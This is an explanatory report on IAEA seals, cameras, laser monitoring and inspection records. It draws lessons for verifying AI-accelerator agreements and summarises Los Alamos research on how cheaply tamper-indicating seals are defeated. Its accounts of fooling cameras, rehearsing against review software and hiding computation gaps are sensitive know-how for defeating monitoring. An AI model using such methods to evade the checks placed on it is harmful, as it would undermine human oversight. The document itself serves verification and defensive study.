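| Bruising material | None | Cracks, and perhaps heat, may let in oxygen | Whole enclosures exist; spray coating under development |

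### What the cameras record

A camera aimed at a container can record a theft through any wall in its view. In early 1976 the IAEA had about 60 optical surveillance systems, most of them film cameras. Inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in hotel bathtubs. By 2016 the agency had more than 1,400 cameras, all of which sent or stored encrypted data.

IAEA cameras take still pictures because these use less battery power than continuous filming and are easier to analyse. Fournier gives intervals of one second to ten minutes or more. According to Richter, the interval has to be much shorter than the fastest possible removal, and at least two pictures should show the item moving so that inspectors can tell its direction. If a crane took half an hour to move a cask, a picture every ten minutes would show the move three times. If a technician could pull a tray of accelerators out of a rack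 in two minutes, the camera would need to take a picture at least once a minute.

Most of these pictures show nothing of interest. A camera can reduce their number by comparing each scene with the one before and saving only those that differ. A radiation detector or an electronic seal can also trigger the camera. Richter puts the reduction at up to a factor of 20, depending on how quiet the area is. In about 1981 Sandia built a scanner that copied changed scenes from film to a video disc, but in busy areas the disc often filled up and the review stopped. Richter considers cameras most effective in places such as spent fuel ponds, where staff do few things that could look like a removal. A data centre where technicians replace parts every day would be harder to monitor.

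The IAEA's current camera, the DCM-C5, belongs to its Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), which the Agency began developing in 2005 with German and American support. By mid-2025 it had almost finished replacing its older cameras with models based on the DCM-C5 and the related DCM-A1. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), the camera signs each picture with a private key, as Sandia's later item monitors do with their messages, then encrypts it and stores it on a memory card, all inside its own housing. The encryption keeps the pictures, and any host secrets they show, from outsiders who steal the card or tap the network.

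The camera's housing is a tamper-indicating enclosure. It combines anodised aluminium, which an inspector can examine, with a mesh of optical fibres that detects penetration electronically. If someone breaks in, the camera destroys its keys, as an EOSS seal does, so the intruder can smash or steal it but cannot use it to sign false pictures.

Because the camera signs and stores pictures at the source, inspectors do not have to trust the equipment further along. Richter notes that the cables and computers can be ordinary commercial products and that outside contractors can repair them. A fault in this equipment need not cause data loss, and inspectors would detect tampering. This advantage disappears when the sensor must be separate from the electronics that sign its data, as is usual with radiation detectors. The inspectorate then has to protect the sensor, the signal cable and the signing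 electronics separately. The IAEA runs such cables through metal conduit, which inspectors have to examine for holes. An AI design that took readings from one chip and signed them in another would have the same weakness unless one enclosure covered both.

Valid signatures on the remaining pictures do not show whether any pictures have been deleted. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes a protocol for cameras and other sensors that numbers signed messages consecutively, so that a deleted message leaves a gap. The NGSS also stores copies on the camera's memory card and on several devices in a separate cabinet.

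The signature also does not show that the scene was real. The host could place a photograph of an undisturbed storeroom in front of the lens, and the camera would sign the resulting image. In the 2000s the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to counter this, which would reveal that the object was only a few centimetres away, however realistic it looked. Synthetic video could make such a fake move convincingly, which raises the same problem for proposals to inspect data centres remotely.

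### Power, transmission and review

A camera can also lose power, either because the host cuts it deliberately or because the supply fails. The older DCM-14 camera could run on its battery for ten days at one picture every ten minutes, or for one day at one picture a minute. Both come to 1,440 pictures, so taking pictures evidently used most of the energy. An inspectorate that wants shorter intervals therefore needs bigger batteries or quicker repairs. The NGSS has backup batteries in both the camera and the cabinet that collects its data.

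Cameras can send their pictures to the IAEA's headquarters or regional offices, so inspectors need not travel to collect them. Remote transmission also lets the IAEA notice a failing camera before it has lost months of pictures. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine use of remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Some hosts worry about a live view of their site, and Richter describes a system that delays each picture by a set time. Reports on the camera's condition should still go out at once.

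Inspectors then have to review the pictures, and 1,400 cameras each taking one every ten minutes would produce about 74 million a year. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, report that inspectors devote considerable resources to this work and had used the same review software for more than two decades. The IAEA has since added deep learning to its new review software to pick out pictures that inspectors should examine. By mid-2025 it had authorised the technique at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

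The Agency reports a substantial reduction in review time but gives no rate of missed events. That rate matters more here than in most uses of image recognition, because the people in the pictures may be trying to escape notice. A host that obtained a copy of the software could practise moving a cask until it found a way that the software did not detect. Human reviewers also miss events, but a host can't rehearse against them as easily.

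### Lasers on welds and around storage areas

Thick-walled casks of spent fuel are laborious to seal and to measure repeatedly, and the IAEA has introduced two laser systems for them. One of them, Laser Mapping for Containment Verification (LMCV), uses the weld that closes the cask as a natural seal. A scanner maps the weld's surface in detail when the cask enters service, and inspectors later scan it again and compare the maps. The weld's irregularities identify the cask, and cutting the cask open and rewelding it would leave a different surface.

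In the 2000s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied an earlier, broader version of the idea, in which a laser would scan a container's entire surface so that a hole anywhere, or a substitute container, would produce a mismatch. The system Fournier describes maps only the closure weld, so inspectors have to cover the rest of the cask in some other way. In 2024 inspectors used LMCV on dry storage casks in Canada and continued testing it in Romania. The IAEA now lists LMCV as available for verification.

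The Laser Curtain for Containment (LCCT) monitors the boundary of a storage area and detects any intrusion. One curtain can replace many seals. A precursor from the 1970s and 1980s swept a laser just above the water of a spent fuel pond to detect anyone lifting an object out. At the end of 2024, the IAEA had LCCT systems at five facilities in four states, including a new one in Finland, and had finished field tests at a German spent fuel store. A third version, with new hardware and software, was in development in 2025.

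However, a failed curtain casts doubt on every cask behind it, rather than on just one as a broken seal would. Inspectors might then have to check them all, unless they had a second source of evidence.

### When one cause disables both layers

Inspectors can use dual containment and surveillance, in which two devices cover each plausible route for removing the material and work independently enough that no single fault or attack should disable both. The IAEA applies this method mainly where the material is difficult to remeasure. In the year to June 2025, the agency approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

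The benefit of a second layer depends almost entirely on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each layer would miss 10 per cent of thefts. If the misses are independent, both layers would miss only 1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared cause disables both, the chance of a missed theft rises to about 6 per cent. Improving the camera so that it misses only 1 per cent of thefts by itself would lower that figure only to 5.1 per cent. The risk is higher still if the host can trigger the shared cause at will, because the host can then wait to steal until both layers are down.

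Inspectors often attach a COBRA seal together with a metal cap seal. Knowing how to forge the metal seal's hidden scratches is little help in forging the COBRA seal's pattern of optical fibres, so the pair gives two separate layers of protection against counterfeiting. Both seals are on the door, so neither protects against a hole cut in the back of the cabinet.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States point out that a second, identical camera provides full redundancy if the first one fails, loses its view or gets knocked out of position. It provides much less protection against an attacker who has found a flaw in the camera's software, because the same attack would work on both. Turning off the lights might also blind both cameras at once.

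A seal and a camera make a better pair because they are vulnerable to different attacks. Someone who cuts through the wall avoids the seal but may appear in the pictures, while a photograph placed in front of the lens can fool the camera but doesn't affect the seal. Connecting the two devices can weaken this independence. For example, an EOSS seal can trigger an NGSS camera to take a picture when somebody opens the loop. If the camera took pictures only on that signal, an intruder who defeated the seal would also prevent the picture. A camera that also takes pictures at regular intervals avoids this. The two devices may also share a power supply, a network or the office that issues their cryptographic keys. Batteries and local storage give some protection against a power cut or a broken network, but none against a corrupt official who can certify false keys for both.

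A power outage could realistically make cameras and electronic seals fail together, even where the host is honest. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant had to use diesel generators. Backup batteries should keep cameras and electronic seals running through a short outage, but in a long one, all devices with the same battery life would stop at about the same time.

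Pairing a powered device with a passive one removes that problem. If a blackout stops a laser curtain, an inspector can still check a cask's weld against its map when the power returns. That check requires access to the site, so the powered device is needed when inspectors cannot get there. During the war in Ukraine, restricted access has limited in-person checks, and the IAEA says unattended monitoring and remote data collection have played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge. A host could defeat both devices by expelling the inspectors and cutting the power, but it could not do so secretly.

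The IAEA also periodically remeasures a small random sample of the material that seals and cameras protect, which could expose a theft that both layers had missed. This works well for drums that inspectors can open, but it is hardest to do with welded casks, for which the Agency most needs two independent layers.

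## How inspectors check seals, and what happens when the record breaks

A seal provides evidence only when someone examines it, and the examination depends on records as much as on the seal. An inspector compares the seal on a drum with the record of the one a colleague attached months or years earlier. A mistake in numbering, photographing, transporting or filing the seal can cause a false alarm or hide a real theft.

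### The life of one seal

Before a metal cap seal, or E-CAP, leaves Vienna, staff photograph its hidden marks. Each seal also has a number, and the IAEA has inspectors record the marking before applying the seal. Richter lists an archive of these records among the requirements for seals because inspectors have to retrieve the same data at the next check. If a clerk files the photograph under the wrong number, the genuine seal will look counterfeit when it comes back.

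Inspectors carry new seals to the site in their luggage, according to the IAEA. The seals have to stay in the Agency's custody during the trip because an E-CAP is open until an inspector snaps its two halves together. Anyone who took one for a few minutes at a hotel could photograph the marks that the closed cap will later hide.

The IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the Agency's magazine, describes a typical day at a plant. A team of two to ten inspectors spends about half an hour getting through security, agrees the day's programme with the operator and starts on the accounting records. In the afternoon the operator accompanies the team inside, where they work for four to six hours with up to 15 kilograms of equipment, carrying most of it by hand to avoid contamination. One of their many tasks is to attach a seal to a drum and note the seal's number and location. The host is then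 left alone with the drum and the seal.

On the return visit, an inspector checks the seal's number, the walls of the drum and the whole length of the wire, then cuts the wire and fits a new seal. Staff in Vienna can study the old seal at length, but they never see the drum. If the field inspector overlooked a patch in its wall or a wire that missed the rim, they can correct the mistake only if there is a photograph.

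A laboratory at IAEA headquarters checks returned seals for radioactivity. The IAEA then combines the examiner's result with accounting data, camera pictures and laboratory samples to draw a yearly conclusion about each state. It drew conclusions for 175 states for 2024.

### Results in Vienna and results on the spot

An inspector who removes an E-CAP leaves the plant without knowing whether it was genuine. Suppose visits are three months apart and a removed seal takes three weeks to reach an examiner and be checked. If the host had replaced the seal the day after the previous visit, the IAEA would find out almost four months later. By then the drum would have a new seal, but that seal could only show whether the drum had been opened since it was attached, so a team would have to go back to measure the contents.

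The newer Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) removes most of this extra delay because inspectors check it at the plant. An inspector who finds a mismatch can stay with the drum, question the operator and perhaps measure the contents the same day. The seal reader's automatic log also makes clerical errors less likely.

Checking on site has drawbacks too. The inspector makes the decisive comparison during a tiring shift with the operator nearby, whereas an E-CAP examiner works in the Agency's own building. Dirt or a new scratch might cause a mismatch, and an inspector short of time may be tempted to accept a poor match. A second check of the photographs in Vienna would guard against that. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, on-site checks must also limit the inspector's exposure to radiation, which favours quick checks. Cody Corbin of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that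 some facilities might not let an inspector bring in a camera.

The IAEA reports that the new seal gives faster results and requires less paperwork, but the agency reports no error rate for either seal. The argument for checking seals on site is therefore based on speed. On-site checks may also catch more tampering, but the published figures don't show that.

### Workload and reliability

In 2021, around 280 inspectors checked 27,900 seals and spent more than 14,600 days in the field. That is roughly 52 days and 100 seals per inspector, or about two seals a day. The inspectors also had to review accounts, check cameras, count spent fuel and collect samples. If each seal took half an hour, including the walk to reach it, two seals would take up between a sixth and a quarter of an inspector's daily time inside the plant.

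Some future sites would need far more seals. Sweden plans to bury its spent fuel, and staff would have to seal transport casks roughly every day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) says handling every seal would be an onerous burden for IAEA inspectors, so it considers letting the operators do it.

Electronic seals, cameras and other unattended systems reduce the number of visits inspectors make, as long as the systems keep working. They were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025, which the IAEA attributes to duplicate components and preventive maintenance.

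Availability measures whether equipment is working, not whether it detects tampering. An electronic seal would still count as available if an intruder defeated it and it went on reporting a closed loop. A seal that erased its keys because somebody drilled into it might count as a failure, even though it had detected an attack. An inspectorate can learn how often its seals detect tampering only by having specialists attack them and counting how many attacks are detected.

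### What a broken seal proves

An inspector who finds a seal's wire cut can no longer rely on the earlier measurement of the drum's contents. The cut doesn't show who made it, when, or whether anything left the drum. A forklift may have snagged the wire, or a thief may have cut it and hoped the inspector would assume it was an accident.

A gap in a camera's record is just as ambiguous, and it can occur even when the camera is working. The IAEA warns that a loss of light makes surveillance inconclusive, and it developed a battery-powered lamp for this reason. The length of the gap limits what could have happened. If a crane needs half an hour to move a cask, it could have moved at most twelve casks during a six-hour gap. It could not have completed a move during a ten-minute gap, so an inspector can dismiss that gap if the pictures before and after it show the crane at rest.

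Devices that respond to tampering can also raise false alarms. An EOSS electronic seal erases its keys when it gets too cold, so a heating failure in a storeroom in winter could presumably leave the seal in the same state as an attack with liquid nitrogen.

| What the inspector finds | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation | Evidence that might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut wire | Accident or emergency work | Someone opened the container | Operator's report, camera pictures, new measurement |
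| Electronic seal with erased keys | Extreme cold or a fault | Someone tried to open or freeze the seal | Marks on the housing, temperature records, other seals nearby |
| Dark pictures | Failed lamp or power cut | Host switched off the lights | Power records, seals in the same room |
| Marks that do not match the archive | Clerical error | Host substituted a counterfeit | Seal number, custody records, second examination |

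Most anomalies are probably innocent, because accidents are common and thefts of nuclear material are rare. Suppose accidents damage one seal in 500. Of the 17,000 passive seals the IAEA verified in 2021, accidents would have damaged 34. If tampering accounted for one more, an inspector who treated every damaged seal as proof of cheating would be wrong 34 times out of 35.

A host that wanted to cheat could break several seals every year through apparent carelessness, so that the break that mattered would look ordinary. The inspectorate can guard against this by measuring the contents after every break, however good the excuse. Repeated accidents would then take up the host's time and disrupt its work without helping it conceal anything.

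### From inquiry to a new baseline

Inspectors start with the evidence that is easiest to get, asking the operator what happened and comparing the answer with maintenance records, camera pictures and any second seal. An operator who reported a snagged wire the day it happened is more credible than one who first reports it during the inspection. Even if the explanation fits the records, it doesn't establish what is in the drum.

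To find that out, inspectors weigh the contents and assay them to determine how much of each isotope they contain. Both steps are necessary. Suppose a drum should hold 100 kilograms of uranium, 4.5 per cent of it uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a thief replaced half the uranium with natural uranium, which is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the contents would still weigh 100 kilograms, but an assay would show about 2.6 kilograms of uranium-235 instead of 4.5.

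Inspectors can estimate enrichment on site with a hand-held detector, because uranium-235 emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. For a more exact measurement, they send a sample to the Agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, which received more than 700 samples of nuclear material in 2021. A newer method called COMPUCEA can analyse uranium from enrichment plants without the delay of shipping samples.

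If the results agree with the accounts, inspectors attach and record new seals, and the new measurement becomes the baseline for later visits. They may never learn who cut the wire, but for most purposes this doesn't matter, because they needed to know whether the uranium was still there. Missing uranium would be a much more serious finding than a broken seal.

This routine depends on the host letting inspectors in. When fighting keeps them out, monitoring can still continue if the host allows the equipment to run. In Ukraine, the IAEA monitors a central spent fuel store at Chornobyl with unattended equipment that transmits its data. Operators have resumed moving spent fuel there from three nuclear power plants, after a suspension that began in 2022. North Korea and Iran, by contrast, openly ended some or all of the monitoring on their territory.

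### North Korea, 2002

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze a small reactor and a plutonium separation plant at Yongbyon. The IAEA monitored the site with seals, cameras, and resident inspectors. A pond there held about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several weapons.

After the agreement broke down, North Korea asked the IAEA in December 2002 to remove its seals and cameras. On 22 December, North Korean staff began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras themselves. The inspectors left on 31 December, and in January 2003 the government announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

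The breach was clearly deliberate, and the IAEA made it public at once, so the monitoring gave the early warning that its designers had intended. But other states did not stop North Korea, which later announced that it had finished separating the plutonium from all the rods by mid-2003. In January 2004 it let an American delegation look into the pond, and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, saw that the rods were gone. His hosts also showed him a jar of what they described as plutonium metal, but he could not check how much they had produced.

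Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement. They resealed the plants and confirmed that the reactor had shut down, which gave them a new baseline for the buildings. They could not establish a baseline for the plutonium because North Korea did not give them access to it. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, which offered a way to estimate past production. North Korea had held the records throughout, so other states wanted to check them against physical samples. The two sides never agreed on terms for sampling, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

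### Iran, 2021 to 2026

The IAEA's monitoring record in Iran broke in stages. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran ended this access in February 2021. Cameras continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings and never gave them to the IAEA. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. During talks on reviving the deal, DW quoted an IAEA warning that the uncertainty would grow for as long as the situation lasted.

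The cameras that Iran removed had monitored compliance with the 2015 deal. Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium under Iran's older safeguards agreement, so they lost track of the centrifuges but kept a good account of the enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98 per cent, of it. The estimate for the rest relied on Iran's reports and past operating records.

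On that day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. The attacks affected seven facilities that held declared nuclear material. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge over the material in all seven, including highly enriched and low-enriched uranium.

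An eighth enrichment-related case was worse, because inspectors had no earlier baseline. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

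To rebuild the record, the IAEA proposed that Iran first submit a special report on the affected facilities and their uranium. The two sides would then agree on how inspectors could reach the sites safely, and the inspectors would verify the report. In September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on the procedures. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and to four facilities in Tehran that the bombs had not hit, but they did not get into any of the bombed sites. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement on 20 November.

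Satellite images provided a little of the missing information. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images gave the IAEA a reason to ask for an inspection, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. By June it could give no information about the current size, composition or location of the enriched uranium.

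Hopes rose that month when Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. The head of the IAEA said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr in June and again in September, but the reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 per cent, far from weapons grade. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also said it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allowed, and asked the Agency to keep information about its programme confidential. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections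 resume*, 2026).

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which the IAEA sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not verified this stock for 17 months.

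Inspectors may still be able to recover much of the uranium record. If Iran opened the sites and inspectors found all 440.9 kilograms, they could weigh and assay it, and the 17 months of missing evidence would matter much less. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because some uranium may lie scattered under collapsed buildings and inspectors might be unable to tell that loss from a theft.

The centrifuges are harder to account for. Inspectors have no independent record of how many Iran's workshops have made since February 2021, so counting the machines Iran showed them would not reveal whether it had hidden others. Even before the war, the IAEA had concluded that it could not restore this part of the record.

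### When there is nothing left to measure

In 1994, North Korea showed how a host can destroy the record of a material's history while leaving the material in place. IAEA inspectors suspected that it had once removed fuel from the Yongbyon reactor and secretly separated plutonium from it. They wanted to set aside selected rods during unloading, because a rod's radioactivity and its position in the core would together show how long the fuel had been there. North Korea unloaded the core without letting them do so. Inspectors could still count the rods, but they no longer knew where each had been, so they could not reconstruct the reactor's history.

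Nuclear work usually leaves physical traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust, and the IAEA can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on a cloth. The dust can reveal the type of material and its age. It may expose activity that the host denied, even if it does not show how much material the host produced.

Computation may leave no comparable evidence. After finding a broken seal on an AI accelerator, an inspector could test the hardware, install new keys and attach a new seal. This would give a baseline for the future, but it would not show what the accelerator had computed since the last reliable record, because the processor overwrites its working data as it runs. Logs and saved models might help, but the host can delete or alter them. If the host had kept the data and settings for a declared training run, an inspector could repeat part of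 it and compare the results. That would test the host's account of the declared run, but it would not rule out other work during the gap.

If the seal on a drum is intact, the inspector does not have to measure the contents again. For past computation, the protected record may be the only measurement, so the site would have to send it to the inspector often. If the record later broke, signed reports the inspector had already received would remain valid, and only the period since the last report would be in doubt. The IAEA could not use Iran's recordings from 2021 and 2022 because they never left Iran.

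An inspector could still calculate the worst case for the missing period, as with the crane and the casks. Suppose each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second and the record is missing for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. In that time, 1,000 accelerators could perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, and 100,000 could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26. If an agreement capped training runs at 10^26 operations, a gap in the records of 1,000 accelerators could not by itself hide a violation, but the same gap for 100,000 could hide 2.6 times the permitted amount. This calculation works only for limits on the amount of computation. Copying a finished model out of the hardware might take minutes, so even a short gap could be long enough to hide it.

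## What tests of seal defeat have found

Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without the next inspection detecting this. Simply cutting a seal off a container does not defeat it, because the inspector will find it damaged or missing (Johnston, 2005, *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*). When North Korean staff cut the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon in 2002, for example, the inspectors knew at once. The best-known attempts to defeat seals came from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The physicist Roger Johnston headed the team from 1992.

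Whether an attack counts as a defeat depends on the inspection as well as the seal. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sort defeats into four types. A type 1 defeat fools an inspector who follows the usual procedure for that seal. A type 2 defeat also fools one who examines the outside with unusual care, and a type 3 defeat fools one who also opens the seal and examines the inside. A type 4 defeat goes undetected even under state-of-the-art forensic analysis. A thorough enough inspection could have detected about 85 per cent of Johnston and Garcia's defeats. They put the other 15 per cent in type 4 because they could think of no method that would reveal them, though they concede that nobody can prove no such method exists.

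The same seal can therefore be easy to defeat in one programme and hard in another. A customs officer might only read the number on a metal cap, whereas the IAEA also checks the hidden marks inside its E-CAPs. A counterfeit with the right number but the wrong marks would fool the officer, but the IAEA should detect it.

### How many designs the team defeated

The team first examined 79 passive seal designs, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control, and defeated them all (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*). It then extended the study to 94 designs and defeated all of those too, in one to three ways each, for a total of 132 defeats (Johnston and Garcia, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*). The sample consisted of 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, 13 plastic seals, 10 metal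 ribbons, 10 bolts, 8 wire loops, 2 secure containers, 2 passive fibre-optic seals and 3 electronic seals. Only the five fibre-optic and electronic seals were of the same general kinds as the IAEA's COBRA and EOSS seals.

The abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports 289 attacks on 198 "additional" seals, but the 198 are almost certainly a running total that includes the first 94, and the 244 designs reported by 2006 include the 198. If the 198 were additional, the total would already have been 292 designs and 421 attacks, yet by 2006 the team was reporting only 244 designs and 393 attacks. Johnston and Garcia's conference paper also gives 289 defeats on 198 designs, without calling the designs additional. On that reading, the team added 15 designs to the original 79, then 104, then 46. Adding 94, 198 and 244 would count many seals two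 or three times.

*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) describes a final sample of 244 seal designs. Half of them protected something critical, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Johnston also uses "nuclear safeguards" for countries' programmes for guarding their own material, so the figure of 46 is not a count of IAEA seals. The article does not list the 46 designs.

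The attackers used simple means. In the study of 94 designs, one person could carry everything an attack needed, and sometimes hide it in a trouser pocket. Some attacks took the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many did not. Johnston told the laboratory's press office that almost anyone with access to a hardware store and a standard machine shop could carry out most of the attacks (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997)). The team could have used a national laboratory's equipment, but by 2006 it had not found a seal that required a sophisticated attack, even among seals in nuclear use.

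### Time, cost and price

*New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, gives the fullest figures for the 244 designs. The table compares them with the results for the first 94.

| Measure | 94 designs | 244 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 393 |
| Attacks included in the averages | All 132 | Only the fastest on each design |
| Mean time to defeat | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
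| Median time to defeat | Not given | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of the first attack | $56 | $78 |
| Median cost of the first attack | Not given | $5 |
| Mean cost of repeating the attack | Not given | 62 cents |
| Correlation between price and time | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The 4.3-minute average covers every attack, including one that took 125 minutes, while the 1.4-minute average leaves out the slower attacks on each seal. The drop therefore does not show that the team became faster or that seals became worse. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of designs were much harder to defeat than the rest. For example, the median time to think of an attack that eventually worked was 12 minutes, but the mean was 2.3 hours. One person working alone defeated each of the 244 designs within about half an hour.

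These times assume a well-practised attacker. Johnston (2006), in the talk *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, defines attack time as the time spent at the container, excluding preparation. Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than inventing it.

A thief beside a parked lorry has to defeat a seal quickly, but a state that has a sealed drum to itself for three months can spare 125 minutes as easily as 43 seconds. For treaty inspections, it is therefore more useful to measure how closely inspectors can examine the seal without detecting the attack. The cost of repeating an attack is relevant in both settings. Once someone has bought the tools and learned the technique, defeating another seal of the same design costs almost nothing, which would matter if one design protected thousands of chips.

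Price was a poor guide to security. Across the 393 attacks, the correlation between a seal's price and the time taken to defeat it was 0.10, so a linear relation with price accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in defeat time. On average, a seal that cost a dollar more took about 0.3 seconds longer to defeat. Technical sophistication was only a slightly better guide, with a correlation of 0.19.

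Johnston offers two reasons why electronic seals did no better. They have more parts to attack, and their inspectors tend to trust the electronic reader even when the seal shows obvious physical damage. Comparing seals by how quickly they can be defeated does leave out some advantages of electronics. A seal that logs each opening and signs its data gives an inspector information that a strip of tape cannot.

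### Simple remedies that few users adopt

Johnston and colleagues found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 per cent of the attacks, and feasible but harder ones for another 27 per cent. If those figures refer to all 393 attacks, about 50 had no practical remedy. These are percentages of attacks, so the percentage of seals that could be made secure may differ. A seal with two known weaknesses stays vulnerable if its user fixes only one.

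Some countermeasures change the seal, but more change how people install and inspect it. A simple seal used carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. Most inspectors, for instance, have no genuine seal beside them for comparison, and many companies dispose of used seals carelessly, which gives forgers a supply of parts. These are weaknesses in what Johnston calls the use protocol, which covers everything that happens to a seal from purchase to disposal, including the informal habits of the people who handle it.

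According to the abstract of the 2002 paper, users almost never make such changes. Johnston and Garcia describe a typical case. A distressed security manager who has just seen a seal defeated asks whether there is a simple fix. After learning that there is, the manager relaxes and never applies it. When users do change a seal or a procedure, they may introduce new weaknesses. The assessors should therefore reassess the changed version, but this rarely happens.

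### What the inspector knows

In Johnston's view, defeating a seal, unlike defeating a lock, is mainly about fooling a person rather than overcoming hardware, even if a machine reads the seal. Two small experiments support this view, though neither involved nuclear inspectors.

In one test, 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference in California tried to identify which food and drug packages an undergraduate had opened quickly with ordinary tools. They did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is easier to defeat than a good seal, but the result shows that general expertise is little help to someone who doesn't know what signs to look for.

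In the second experiment, the team made counterfeit impressions of clay seals, using materials available thousands of years ago, and asked volunteers to pick them out. The volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. The counterfeits were on average 7.5 or 9.5 per cent smaller than the originals, depending on the material used to copy them. A volunteer who knew this and had an original to measure could have identified them fairly reliably. But nobody told the volunteers what to look for, and some did not have the original in front of them.

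The volunteers also called too many genuine impressions fake, although they knew that counterfeits were in the minority. Johnston and Garcia call this error a false reject, and call missing a real attack a false accept. An inspector can usually reduce one error only by making more of the other. Suppose, to use invented rates, that a warning about counterfeits made inspectors more suspicious and raised their false-reject rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Over the 17,000 passive seals that the IAEA checked in 2021, false rejects would rise from 17 to 170, each of which might lead to a new measurement and an awkward conversation with the host. Unlike general suspicion, better knowledge of what an attack looks like should reduce both errors.

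Johnston and colleagues conclude that inspectors need substantial training, many samples of attacked seals and a good deal of practice. They say inspectors should learn the weaknesses of the particular seal they use and look for the most likely attacks. This advice is based on long experience. The Los Alamos papers report no trial comparing trained and untrained inspectors, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Manufacturers have little reason to help by listing warning signs, because the list would also reveal their product's weaknesses.

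The same advice applies to seals with electronic readers, such as the FVPS, because an inspector who relies on the reader's screen may not look at the rest of the drum.

### Anti-evidence seals

According to Johnston, the main weakness of existing seals is in storing evidence of an opening, more than in detecting it. Cutting a wire seal reliably records the opening, but the seal must then preserve that record for weeks or months, during which the intruder can hide the damage, erase it or replace the whole seal. Johnston's team proposes an anti-evidence seal, which receives or generates a secret at installation and erases it if it detects an opening. The inspector later checks for the secret and treats its absence as a sign of tampering. An intruder who replaces the seal with a perfect copy of the hardware would still need to know the secret to pass the inspection.

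One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container. When someone switches it on, it generates a random number as its key. Each minute it uses the key and the time to calculate a two-letter code, but displays nothing. When light enters the container, the seal displays the time and the code for that minute, and erases the key within a few microseconds. An inspector who opens the container compares the displayed time and code with the inspectorate's own calculation. If an intruder opened the container earlier, the display still shows that earlier time. The intruder cannot calculate the right code for the time of the inspection because the seal has erased the key.

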